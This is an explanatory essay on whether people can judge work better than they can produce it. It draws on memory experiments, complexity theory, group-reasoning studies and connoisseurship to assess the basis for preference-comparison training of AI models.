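# The generation–verification gap in human cognition as grounds for judgment-based AI training

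## Do people recognize more than they can recall, and what does that show?

People can often recognize good work that they could not have produced, such as a well-argued essay or a well-played piece of music. The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well someone can judge answers to a task and how well they can produce them. AI developers rely on this gap when they train assistants. They can pay people to write demonstrations, which are answers for a model to imitate. They can also ask people, known as raters, to make preference comparisons, choosing the better of two answers that a model has written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict raters' choices, and then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

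If people judge better than they write, comparisons could improve a model beyond what demonstrations can teach it. But raters would eventually have to judge above their own level, which means correctly ranking two answers that are both better than anything they could write. That is harder than telling good work from bad, and evidence that people can do the easier task doesn't establish that they can do the harder one.

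Psychologists have measured one version of the gap in memory experiments since at least the 1920s. In a recall test, people study some material, usually a list of words, and later have to produce it, either without hints (free recall) or with a hint for each item, such as the word that stood beside it on the list (cued recall). In a recognition test, people see the studied items mixed with new ones and have to identify the old ones, either by answering yes or no to each item or by choosing the old item from a set (forced choice). People usually score much higher on recognition.

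### Recall can fail twice

The traditional explanation is the two-stage theory, also known as the generate–recognize theory. It holds that people recall by searching memory for candidates, checking each one (was this word really on the list?), and reporting only those that pass. In a recognition test the experimenter supplies the candidate, so the person only has to check it, which leaves one step that can go wrong instead of two.

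Suppose someone studies 100 words, the search later brings 50 of them to mind, and the check passes 80% of the studied words it is applied to. The person recalls 40 words. If the same person is shown all 100, 80 pass. The difference comes entirely from the 50 words that never came to mind, 40 of which would have passed. With good hints, the search might find 90 words instead of 50, and recall would rise to 72 while recognition stayed at 80. In general, if *g* is the chance that the search finds a studied word and *r* is the chance that the check passes it, recall is *g* × *r*, recognition is *r*, and the gap is *r* × (1 − *g*).

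This account predicts that the gap can shrink to zero but never reverse, since *g* cannot exceed 1. It also predicts that a person will recognize any word they recall, since that word has already passed the check.

The strongest evidence that people recognize things well comes from studies of pictures. In *Perception and memory for pictures* (1970), Standing, Conezio and Haber showed people 2,560 photographs for ten seconds each. When later shown an old photograph beside a new one, people chose the old one more than 90% of the time, even up to three days later. Cutting the viewing time to one second lowered accuracy only slightly.

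In Standing's *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), five students viewed 10,000 slides over five days, for five seconds each. Right after the last session, they saw 160 pairs of slides and marked the more familiar one in each pair. They made 27.2 errors on average, which is 83% correct. Someone with no memory of the pictures would get about half the pairs right by guessing, so Standing assumed one lucky guess for every error. That leaves about 160 − (2 × 27.2) = 105.6 pairs in which people remembered the picture, or 66%, which corresponds to some 6,600 of the 10,000 pictures. People still remembered many words, though fewer than pictures. Two days after seeing 1,000 words once, they retained about 615, compared with 770 for the same number of ordinary pictures.

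Standing also tested recall and recognition of the same items. Groups of ten people studied 200 items each, spent 40 minutes writing down what they remembered (a short description, in the case of pictures), and then took 40 two-choice recognition trials. These are the average results out of 200, with the recognition figures corrected for guessing:

| Material | Recalled | Recognized (estimate) | Ratio |
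|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 51.6 | 175 | 3.4 |
| Words, heard | 37.5 | 142.5 | 3.8 |
| Nonsense syllables | 11.25 | 48.5 | 4.3 |
| Words, seen | 24.5 | 134.5 | 5.5 |

### Words that people could recall but not recognize

An experiment contradicted the two-stage theory's second prediction, that people can recognize any word they can recall. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, sixteen psychology students learned 48 pairs of words and then had unlimited time to pick out the second word of each pair in a recognition test. On average, they failed to recognize 4.6 words, almost one in ten, that they could recall when they saw the first word of the pair.

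Tulving and Thomson (1973) found that people can sometimes recall words they fail to recognize. People studied words next to weakly related partners, such as *water* next to *whisky*. Then the experimenters gave them a strong associate, *lake*, and they wrote down the words it brought to mind, which often included *water*. Next, they circled any word on their own lists that they remembered studying. Finally, they saw *whisky* again and tried to recall its partner. They failed to circle many of the studied words they had written down, but recalled some of those same words when they saw the original partner. Psychologists call this recognition failure of recallable words.

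The procedure is awkward for the theory because it makes both stages observable. The search has worked, since the person has written down *water*, but the check has failed. Yet a minute later the person recalls the word, so recall cannot simply be a search followed by that same check.

Tulving and Thomson explain this with the encoding specificity principle, which holds that people store a word as they understood it at the time, together with its surroundings, and that a cue works to the extent that it matches what they stored. For example, *water* studied alongside *whisky* is stored with a slightly different meaning from *water* in a lake. Thomson and Tulving (1970) had already found that weak associates helped people recall a word if they had studied the two together, while strong associates that had not been on the study list did not help. Muter (1978) found that people also fail to recognize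 general knowledge that they can recall. They may pass over *Cooper* when asked which surnames in a list are famous, then supply it when asked who wrote *The Last of the Mohicans*.

Not everyone accepted the conclusion. Olson's (1975) doctoral dissertation, *Encoding Specificity*, raised the possibility that the effect was an artifact of the procedure and the data analysis. Postman (1975) found that strong associates did help recall even when people had studied the word with a weak partner, contrary to the principle. The two-stage theory can also be rescued by granting that recognition involves some search, since a person who sees *water* still has to find the right memory of it. Rabinowitz, Mandler and Barsalou (1977) described recognition failure as another case of retrieval failure. That seems a reasonable repair, but it gives up the idea that recognition is recall without the search.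 People usually recognize far more than they recall, but recognition is still a kind of remembering and can fail when the item appears in an unfamiliar context.

### Why the two scores do not compare

People can also fail to recognize the correct design of an object they have handled thousands of times. Nickerson and Adams (1979) showed people 15 drawings of a US penny and asked them to pick out the only accurate one. According to *how well do you know the penny*, by the blogger iceman, a little over 40% chose correctly. Guessing would give about 7%, so people knew something about the design, but not much.

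The usual explanation is that people keep only the details they need. *What's going on?* (1998), from the science museum Exploratorium, points out that telling a penny from a dime takes very few. Merely seeing a coin often adds little to people's memory of its details. In *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins*, people who studied an unfamiliar Liberty dime for one minute recalled it better than the penny in their pockets, even a week later.

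People are good at recognizing 10,000 snapshots, each seen once, but bad at recognizing a penny, and much of the difference is due to the wrong options. Standing picked the new slide in each pair at random, so an old picture of an ox might sit next to a new one of a train, and remembering almost anything about the old picture would be enough to choose correctly. The false pennies differed from the true one only in details. Standing knew of just one clear case of poor picture memory in the literature, by Goldstein and Chance (1970), who had deliberately built their items to be confusable. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) add that the similarities that matter may be unknown to the experimenter and may vary from person to person. A given memory therefore has no single recognition score, because an experimenter can raise or lower the score by changing the wrong options.

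Guessing also distorts the comparison by raising recognition scores. After the usual correction for guessing, the penny result implies that somewhat over a third of people knew the design. If those same people had chosen between two drawings instead of 15, the guessers would have been right half the time and the score would have been near 68%, even though nobody remembered more. Guessing adds little to recall scores, because a person who has forgotten a word is very unlikely to produce it by chance. Standing treated that probability as negligible.

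Another problem with yes-or-no tests is that people differ in how readily they say yes. Someone who calls every item "old" will recognize 100% of the old ones. Nickerson warned in a 1965 paper on picture memory that recognition rates mean little unless we also know how often people answered "old". In that experiment, 89% of participants leaned slightly towards "new".

The standard remedy is a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"). It uses two numbers: the hit rate, which is the share of old items that a person calls old, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of new items that the person wrongly calls old. Convert each into a *z*-score, meaning its position on a standard bell curve in units of standard deviations. Then

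*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

An eager person might say yes to 84% of old items and 50% of new ones. The *z*-scores are about 1 and 0, so *d′* is 1. A cautious person might say yes to 50% of old items and 16% of new ones, which gives *z*-scores of 0 and about −1 and again a *d′* of 1. The two are equally good at telling old from new, despite their different hit rates. A person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms would have a *d′* of 2, and someone who says yes to everything, or flips a coin, has a *d′* of zero.

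For a choice between two items, the formula becomes √2 × *z*(share correct), so 83% correct on the 10,000 pictures gives a *d′* of about 1.35. Standing used the same measure in another experiment, in which four people had to find one old item among 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. With words, they were right about 84% of the time with two options and 59% with 32, but *d′* was higher with 32 options (2.36) than with two (1.43). With only four people, the *d′* figures are noisy, but they show no sign that memory got worse as options were added.

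Using *d′* does not correct for how easy the wrong options are. A *d′* of 2 describes very different memories depending on whether the wrong options are random snapshots or doctored pennies. It also does not put recall on the same scale as recognition, because someone writing on a blank sheet has no fixed set of wrong items to accept or reject. The ratios in Standing's table are therefore good evidence that recall leaves out much of what people have stored, but they do not reliably show how large the gap is in any other task.

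### Language models and invented facts

Experimenters can seldom know everything a person has already encountered, but they can control a language model's exposure more tightly. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied the gap for factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight small open models only on sentences stating each fact in different words. They then asked the models to produce the answer ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and, separately, to judge whether a proposed answer was right. They gave right and wrong proposals equal weight, so a model that always said yes would score 50%.

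The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could generate it. For part of training, verification was well above chance while generation was close to zero. More training usually closed the gap, though it never closed in one of the smallest models. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and leveled off higher.

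Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers and trained the models on rewritten sentences. The models gave the new answer and stopped giving the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. Nothing in the new training material marked the old answer as wrong. Davidson and colleagues see the same risk in real life, where news of a change rarely includes a retraction of the old information.

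Larger commercial models behaved similarly. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, for a *d′* of about 2. The choice of wrong answers mattered here too, as it did with the doctored pennies. In the researchers' example, a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France more easily than "London". With the weekly Billboard song chart, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song picked at random from the top ten.

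The resemblance to human memory is suggestive, but the causes may differ. A model that verifies only has to choose between two short answers, while a model that generates has to get a whole sequence of words right and can make a mistake at each step. The experiments show that, in these models, exposure too weak to support production can still support checking, but they don't show that people work the same way.

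### What a rater has to go on

All of these judges, human and machine, had come across the right answer before. Recognition memory matches an item to a stored trace of an earlier encounter. A rater comparing two outputs from an AI model is usually reading both for the first time, and so has no trace of either to match. When familiarity does play a part, it may even mislead, as when the updated models kept confirming answers that were no longer true.

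Memory research supports a generation–verification gap that comes from retrieval. A rater who once learned which vitamin prevents scurvy but can't recall it will leave it out of a demonstration. The same rater has a good chance of choosing the right answer when it is shown beside one that names the wrong vitamin. This is a reason to collect comparisons as well as demonstrations for factual content, although it weakens as the wrong answers become more plausible.

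The advantage of recognition over recall extends only as far as what the rater has learned. Suppose a person can name ten capital cities unprompted but would recognize sixty. Given two lists of proposed capitals, one with 40 correct and the other with 30, this person might well prefer the better list, even though he or she could write neither. In a narrow sense, that is judging above one's own level. But it works because the person knows more capitals than he or she can recall, and it doesn't extend beyond those sixty. In the classic experiments, people told old items from new ones and never ranked two good answers, so the experiments did not test even this limited ability. If an essay or a proof is better than anything the rater could have written with every relevant memory at hand, recognition memory gives no reason to expect the rater to pick it over a slightly worse one.

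## Can people recognize a correct solution or argument that they could not find?

A rater who has never seen an answer before cannot recognize it from memory, but may still be able to check it. Someone who has been stuck on a crossword clue for ten minutes can often see at once that a friend's suggestion fits both the clue and the squares. The clue is hard because the solver has to search through many possible words to find one that fits. People who believe that checking is generally easier than producing often cite computer scientists' formal theory of such problems.

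### Problems that come with a quick check

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a fast method can check, even if finding the evidence takes a very long time.

Suppose someone has a list of 50 twenty-digit numbers and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly a given total. If they are shown a selection that does, they can confirm it with at most 49 additions. To find one themselves, the obvious method is to try all 2⁵⁰ selections, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that tries a billion per second needs 13 days to get through them. Each extra number on the list adds at most one addition to the check but doubles the number of selections to try.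 Cleverer methods exist, but nobody knows one that stays fast as the lists and the numbers get longer.

If P equals NP, a fast method exists for this problem and for every other problem in NP. If P differs from NP, some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Most computer scientists expect that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of an algebraic analogue, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a certain formula. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that this does not settle the original question because ordinary computation may be much more powerful than addition and multiplication alone. He considers P versus NP still "far out of reach for man or machine".

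In some related problems, people can in principle judge above their own level, meaning they can correctly rank two pieces of work that are both better than they could make. For example, a person given two routes through the same 100 cities, both shorter than any they could devise, can tell which is better by adding up the distances. This works because a route's quality is a single number that anyone can compute.

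NP is a limited model for judgment in general because computer scientists defined it to contain only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Among problems selected this way, checking naturally tends to be easier than solving. For other problems, checking can be harder. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, since one that prints "hello" will do. Deciding whether somebody else's program will stop can be very hard, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do it for every program. A short program could search for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stop if it finds one. Knowing whether it will ever stop requires knowing whether those axioms are consistent.

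But a buyer who asked for a program that stops can reject such a program and ask for one that obviously stops. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand at least six inches high, and gets one so close to six inches that only a laboratory could measure it, can ask for a taller pile. Buyers don't need to judge everything a supplier might produce, as long as they can get good work that is easy to check.

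That reply deals well with doubtful work but less well with bad work that looks good. A supplier who profits from the buyer's mistakes has a reason to hide flaws, and the buyer then has to search all of the work for a flaw hidden in one place. Defenders of the reply answer that a third party can do the searching, since a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. That helps, but a buyer who has confirmed ten flaws still doesn't know whether there is an eleventh, because there may be no short proof that the work has no more flaws.

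The everyday evidence is open to the same dispute. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less time than writing one, and auditors catch some frauds with a fraction of the effort it took to commit them. But nobody expects reviewers and auditors to catch everything, so their job is easier than it seems. Whether a partial check is good enough depends on what happens to the errors they miss. Raters who compare two outputs also have less freedom than buyers, because they have to choose the better one and cannot reject both.

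The difficulty of checking an answer can depend heavily on whether the answer comes with its reasons. Suppose someone multiplies 83 by 97 and claims that 8,051 is the product of two primes. A person given only that claim has to look for a factor, and dividing by each prime in order means trying 22 primes before reaching 83. A person who also receives the two factors only has to multiply them and check that each is prime.

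Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on training AI, gives examples of tasks on both sides:

| Easier to check than to produce | About the same | Harder to check than to produce |
|---|---|---|
| A sudoku or crossword | The sum of two 900-digit numbers | The factual claims in an essay |
| A website like Instagram | Some data-processing programs | A claim that a new diet is healthy |
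| An answer that takes hundreds of web pages to find | | Many scientific hypotheses |

The Instagram example overstates how easily a layperson can check a solution. A layperson can quickly see that photographs upload and comments appear, but not that the site stores passwords safely. The diet is a better example than it may seem, because an assistant can produce such advice in seconds, while testing whether it benefits people in general would take years.

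Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, and good tests do much the same for a programming exercise. But someone has to make the key first, which may not be possible for a problem that no one has solved.

According to Wei, AI learns a task more easily if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and many solutions are easy to rank by quality. Ranking matters most for judging work above one's own level, but most AI benchmarks only mark an answer right or wrong. That kind of check can separate a correct proof from a faulty one but cannot rank two correct proofs.

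### Sensing that an answer exists

Even when a problem allows a fast check, people may carry it out badly. They may also have some sense of a solution before they have one to check. Psychologists study this with word triads, in which people see three words and judge whether a fourth links them all. SEA links SALT, DEEP and FOAM, while other triads have no linking word.

In *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, Zander, Horr and colleagues (2015) gave this task to German-speaking students in a brain scanner. The students had four seconds to decide whether a triad had no linking word, had one they could not name yet, or had one they could name. The 19 students in the analysis correctly classified 74.7% of the solvable triads, but only 51.2% of the unsolvable ones.

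The students also called 48.8% of the unsolvable triads solvable, so the first figure overstates how well they could tell the two kinds apart. Their *d′*, which allows for this readiness to say yes, is only about 0.7. At that *d′*, students shown one triad of each kind would be expected to pick the solvable one about 69% of the time.

Some of the hits came from students who had already found the word, rather than sensing that one existed. To separate these cases, the researchers showed two letters after each judgment and asked whether the word the student had in mind began with them. For solvable triads, these were the first two letters of the linking word. Students answered yes for about 23% of the solvable triads. They had judged 63.6% of the rest solvable, compared with the same 48.8% of unsolvable triads, which lowers *d′* to about 0.38. A stricter count, which includes only the answer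 "there is one but I can't name it yet", gives 44.7% for solvable triads and 37.2% for unsolvable ones, or a *d′* of about 0.19. If students had been asked to pick the solvable triad from a pair, they would have been right about 61% of the time on the first count and 55% on the second.

Both results are statistically different from guessing, but they are small, and the separation is imperfect because it relies on students' reports of what they had in mind. After the scan, students could write down the linking word for only about 63% of the triads they had claimed to know. The two letters could also have prompted students to think of a word they hadn't already had in mind. These errors push the estimate in different directions, and the data don't show which was larger.

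Zander and colleagues think that each word weakly activates its associates in memory, and that the activation builds up when all three words share an associate. In a preliminary study, 25 other people read a triad and then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. When the string appeared 20 milliseconds after the triad, they accepted the linking word in 759 milliseconds on average and an unrelated word in 801. When it appeared after 1.2 seconds, the advantage disappeared. *Intuition and Insight*, a review of the field by Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), similarly describes intuition as a product of past experience. Only someone who already associates all three words with the sea can sense that they belong together, so judging the triads seems to involve a faint form of retrieval.

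The researchers also tried to produce false hunches by showing people a synonym of one of the three words shortly before some of the unsolvable triads. This seemed to work in a pilot, where seven people called 84% of those triads solvable. But the 19 students in the scanner called only 47% of them solvable, which was no higher than the rate for the other unsolvable triads.

Raters are usually in a better position than these students because they can see the proposed answer. Someone who is told "sea" can try it against each of the three words. The triad experiments measured only what people sense before they have an answer to test.

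### When someone else supplies the solution

People in a discussion group are closer to the position of a rater, since they hear an answer together with reasons for it. One striking result comes from the Wason selection task. People see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7, along with the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". They have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule. Many choose E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could.

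Moshman and Geil (1998) found that only 10–20% of people solved the standard version of this task alone, but 70–80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. In the usual pattern, which psychologists call "truth wins", a group adopts the right answer as long as one member has understood the problem. If a share *p* of people can solve a problem alone, a group of *n* people has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including at least one solver. For groups of five, that is 41% if *p* is 0.1 and 67% if *p* is 0.2. Truth wins could therefore account for most of the improvement, but some groups probably also found the answer without having a solver at the start. Discussion helped those groups produce the solution, so they did not succeed only by recognizing it.

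Laughlin and Ellis (1986) set out conditions under which a group should adopt the correct answer if one member has it. Together, these conditions make an answer demonstrable. One is that the members who cannot solve the problem know enough about the subject to recognize and accept a correct solution if someone proposes it. Another is that the member who has the solution is able and willing to demonstrate it and has time to do so. The first of these nearly assumes that people can recognize solutions they could not find, so it is partly true by definition that people can recognize demonstrable answers. Researchers need to measure how often ordinary people meet that condition.

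Trouche, Sander and Mercier measured this with single written arguments in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). Their first experiment used three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10.

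The 42 students answered each problem, explained their answer and then read an earlier participant's argument for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Students who had answered wrongly read an argument for the right answer in 40 cases and switched to it in 18 of them (45%). Students who had answered correctly read an argument for the wrong answer in 35 cases and never switched.

Nobody switched to a wrong answer, but those students had already solved the problem, so they were not judging anything beyond what they could produce. The 45% figure is relevant to the gap, but taken alone it could simply reflect people giving way when someone contradicts them.

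The researchers used a second problem to rule that out. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes whether or not she is married. If she is, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

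Of 215 people who tried this problem online, only 19 (9%) answered yes for a valid reason. Another 166 gave the usual wrong answer, and 65 of these (39%) switched after reading a short argument for "yes". When asked to justify the new answer, 62 of the 65 did so correctly, so they had evidently followed the argument and were not just deferring to it.

The control experiment changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The answer now depends on Linda and cannot be determined. The researchers showed people the same arguments as before, but the one for "yes" was no longer valid. It persuaded only one of 26 people, whereas 21 of 50 had accepted it for the original question. Treating these as a false-alarm rate of 4% and a hit rate of 42% gives a *d′* of about 1.6, though this estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate rests on one person's change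 of mind. Most of those 26 people would presumably have failed the original problem, as nine in ten do, but they could still tell that the argument did not work.

This is good evidence for a generation–verification gap in reasoning, but it also shows that the ability to recognize a correct argument is incomplete. More than half of the people who read the valid one-sentence argument kept their wrong answer. The researchers then tested five arguments chosen at random from those written by successful participants, which persuaded between 33% and 63% of readers. The differences could be due to chance, but even the most persuasive argument left more than a third of readers unconvinced.

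### Do groups follow reasons or confidence?

A rival explanation of why truth wins is that groups follow their most confident member. People with the right answer tend to be more confident, so a group that always did this would often get the right answer even if no one else judged the reasons. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) found some support for this when pairs of people worked on easy mathematical problems. Pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in 7 of the 12 cases where it was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who alone have the right answer sometimes keep it to themselves if they are unsure of it.

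How confident the arguers sounded cannot explain the results with written arguments, because the researchers chose arguments without phrases like "it's obvious" or "I guess", and readers could not hear tone of voice. Readers who were sure of their wrong answer were not harder to persuade. On the question about Linda, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be chance.

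Confident people have more chance to sway others in face-to-face discussion, so Trouche and colleagues had students in Neuchâtel answer the Linda question alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven of the 12 groups with a solver adopted the solver's answer, including four in which someone else was the most confident member. The researchers excluded the twelfth group, which rejected the answer, on the ground that people such as widowers might count as neither married nor unmarried. Three other groups found the answer although no member had it at the start. Afterwards the students worked alone on two new problems, one with the same logic and one where the answer could not be determined. Of the 55 who had ended the discussion with the right answer, 31 solved both, which they could not have done by always answering yes.

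Groups of 10-year-olds did almost as well on two arithmetic problems, where 14 of the 15 groups that had a solver chose the right answer. They did worse on a third problem, in which a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because paying €80 for a stamp just sold for €70 feels like losing the first gain. Only 8 of 13 groups chose the right answer. In seven of the 13, the most confident child was not a solver, and only four of those seven groups chose correctly.

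The children who solved the stamp problem did so properly, by adding up what the collector paid and received. Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children could not explain what was wrong with the other answer. As support, the researchers cite an experiment in which the collector trades two different objects instead of one. The share of undergraduates giving the tempting wrong answer fell from 46% to 12%, although the sums were the same.

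A rater choosing between two outputs can face the same difficulty when one has a correct argument and the other has an appealing but faulty one. Following the correct argument may not be enough. The rater may also have to find the flaw in the other, and the correct output may not mention it.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

People may also judge better than they produce because they put less effort into checking their own work. This is hard to test because other people's arguments may differ in quality from their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by having people judge their own arguments without realizing the arguments were theirs.

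In the first of two experiments, 237 people recruited online solved five logic puzzles, choosing among five possible conclusions and explaining each choice. They then saw each puzzle again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument attributed to "another participant", and could change their mind. For one puzzle, the researchers told people they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real answer and argument as the other participant's. The substituted answer was the correct one for people who had answered wrongly, and the most common wrong one for people who had answered correctly.

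When the researchers described the swap at the end, 53% said they had noticed it, and the main analysis excludes them. Many of them may not have noticed at the time, because only about a third could say which puzzle had changed. People who had solved the puzzle were more likely to report noticing (64%, against 41% of those who had not solved it), so the people who remained were less likely than the full sample to have solved it. The results may not hold for people who pay closer attention.

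The 108 people in the main analysis treated what were really their own arguments as follows:

| Their original answer | Accepted the argument | Rejected it | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 26 | 18 | 41% |
| Invalid | 22 | 42 | 66% |

Participants rejected 56% of the arguments they had written minutes earlier, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. The share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62%.

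Much of that rise would have happened without any ability to tell good arguments from bad. Because of the way the swap worked, a person who rejected an argument for a wrong answer automatically ended up with the right one. Let *v* be the share of people whose original answer was valid, and let *r* be the share of arguments that people reject. If they reject arguments at random, the share who end up correct is

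*v*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *v*)*r*.

With *v* = 0.41 and *r* = 0.56, this comes to 0.18 + 0.33 = 0.51. Random rejection would have raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 51%, so only about half of the improvement reflects discrimination between valid and invalid arguments. Rejecting every argument unread would have raised it to 59%. A fairer measure counts accepting a valid argument as a hit (59%) and accepting an invalid one as a false alarm (34%). This gives a *d′* of about 0.6, which is real discrimination but well below the figure for the Linda arguments.

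The second experiment produced almost the same result. People who did not report noticing the swap rejected 69% of their own arguments for invalid answers and 43% of those for valid ones. The share of correct answers rose from 43% to 64%, while random rejection at the same overall rate would again have raised it to 51%.

An extra step in this experiment shows how little people check their reasoning while they produce it. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could revise the answer. On the puzzle that the researchers later swapped, 24% of participants with a valid answer and 20% of those with an invalid one abandoned their answer at this stage. Writing an argument did not help them tell their good answers from their bad ones, whereas reading the same argument as a stranger's did, to some extent. Practice is also an unlikely explanation for the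 later improvement, because seeing the puzzle a second time had not helped.

This suggests that people who write demonstrations for AI training may leave in mistakes they would notice in someone else's work. But the advantage may depend on disagreement. After the swap, people thought the argument contradicted their own answer, which gave them a reason to look for faults. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) found that people are worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when they agree with the conclusion. A rater who guesses wrong and then reads an output that confirms the guess has little reason to check it closely.

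### Which tasks allow a demonstration?

All these problems have short solutions that an ordinary adult has the concepts to follow. Researchers chose them partly for that reason, much as computer scientists defined NP as the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The results change when a problem lacks such a solution. Stanovich and West (1999) found that on some problems, such as those about weighing base rates, arguments for the standard answer persuaded people no better than arguments against it. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave children a problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, and discussion made their answers worse.

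Trouche, Sander and Mercier don't think that these cases count against people's ability to judge arguments. Experts argued for a long time about the first kind of problem, and we can hardly expect 13-year-olds to work out angular speed for themselves. That is a fair defense of human reasoning, but a rater who lacks a concept that the better answer depends on is in the same position as the children, and may have sensible reasons for preferring the worse answer.

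Often only part of an assistant's work can be shown to be correct. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Given enough time, a rater can check the dates against the lease and look up any law the letter cites. But nobody can prove from the text whether a firm letter or a friendly one is more likely to get the boiler repaired. If both letters have their facts right, the rater's choice will depend entirely on judging which is more likely to work.

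Developers may not need a human judge when they can state exactly what counts as correct. Tests can score a program, and software can certify a proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports one AI-generated result with a certified proof that apparently no human has yet understood. Human comparisons are most useful for the remaining tasks, such as advice, explanation and most writing, where correctness is only part of what makes one answer better than another. The psychological evidence for a gap is strongest for logical and mathematical problems, where training depends least on human judgment. How far that evidence supports preference comparisons therefore depends on how much of an assistant's work resembles the Linda question rather than the letter to the landlord.

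## Can critics, tasters and spectators judge well what they cannot make?

A rater choosing between two letters to a landlord cannot prove which is better, but many people make judgments like this for a living. Few film critics direct films, and few wine tasters make wine. Connoisseurship is the skill of telling better work from worse, learned by comparing many examples instead of making any. If connoisseurs judge reliably, someone could be a good rater of writing without being a good writer.

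The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the classic description of a good critic in *Of the Standard of Taste*. Such a critic needs good sense, delicacy of taste, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume did not list the ability to make the works being judged. He thought practice improves judging just as it improves making, but a critic can practice by studying other people's work.

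To explain delicacy of taste, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is emptied, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that the two men would have tasted just as well if nobody had emptied the cask, but they would have had a harder time convincing anyone. Most judgments of writing can't be confirmed by physical evidence of this kind. Hume relies instead on the joint verdict of good critics and on admiration that lasts for centuries, which doesn't help someone rating an answer a model has just written.

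In his remarks on comparison, Hume says that people who have seen only crude paintings admire them, and that people generally take the most finished work they know for the best possible. On this view, the best work a judge has seen sets the limit of their judgment, and that work may be far better than anything they could make. This is encouraging for AI training, since most people have read much better prose than they can write, but less so when an output is better than anything the rater has read.

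Hume also accepted that some disagreements have no right answer. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. Some disagreement between raters is presumably like this, and better judgment would not remove it.

### Hearing and seeing more than one can produce

The simplest cases of people judging better than they can produce are in perception. Berko and Brown (1960) described a child who called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When an adult asked whether it was his "fis", he rejected the word. When the adult said "fish", he agreed: "Yes, my fis." He could apparently hear a difference between two sounds that he could not produce in his own speech. However, some children pronounce such sounds differently in ways too slight for adults to notice, so a child's production may be better than it seems.

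The evidence from singing is firmer. Pfordresher and Brown asked 79 people to imitate short, unfamiliar melodies. The review *Acquired and congenital disorders of sung performance* reports that ten of them sang about a semitone or more off pitch and tended to compress the intervals between notes, yet could tell pitches apart as well as the good singers. A poor singer of this kind could probably judge which of two better singers stays more in tune, because the correct notes are fixed and singing badly does not prevent someone from hearing who is closer to them.

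People can also produce something correctly without being able to judge it. People with congenital amusia, or tone-deafness, have trouble noticing pitch changes smaller than a semitone and telling rising pitches from falling ones, according to *The Linked Dual Representation model of vocal perception and production*. Loui and colleagues (2008) found that tone-deaf people who heard a pair of notes could sing the interval back in the right direction but could not say whether it had gone up or down. *Dissociation of tone merger and congenital amusia in Hong Kong Cantonese* describes both kinds of mismatch in speech. Some speakers hear the difference between two tones but do not produce it, while others produce a difference between another two tones but do not hear it. Perception is therefore not just an early stage that everyone passes through on the way to production.

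Cohen and Bennett (1997) concluded in *Why can't most people draw what they see?* that people draw badly mainly because they misperceive the object. This suggests that drawing is not another case where people see accurately but lack the manual skill to reproduce what they see. Cohen and Bennett considered four possible sources of error, which Chamberlain and Wagemans list as misperceiving the object, misperceiving the drawing, lacking motor skill, and making poor decisions about what to represent. They had people trace photographs as well as draw from them. Tracing also requires control of the pencil, but it shows the person where each line should go. They reached their conclusion by ruling out the other three sources.

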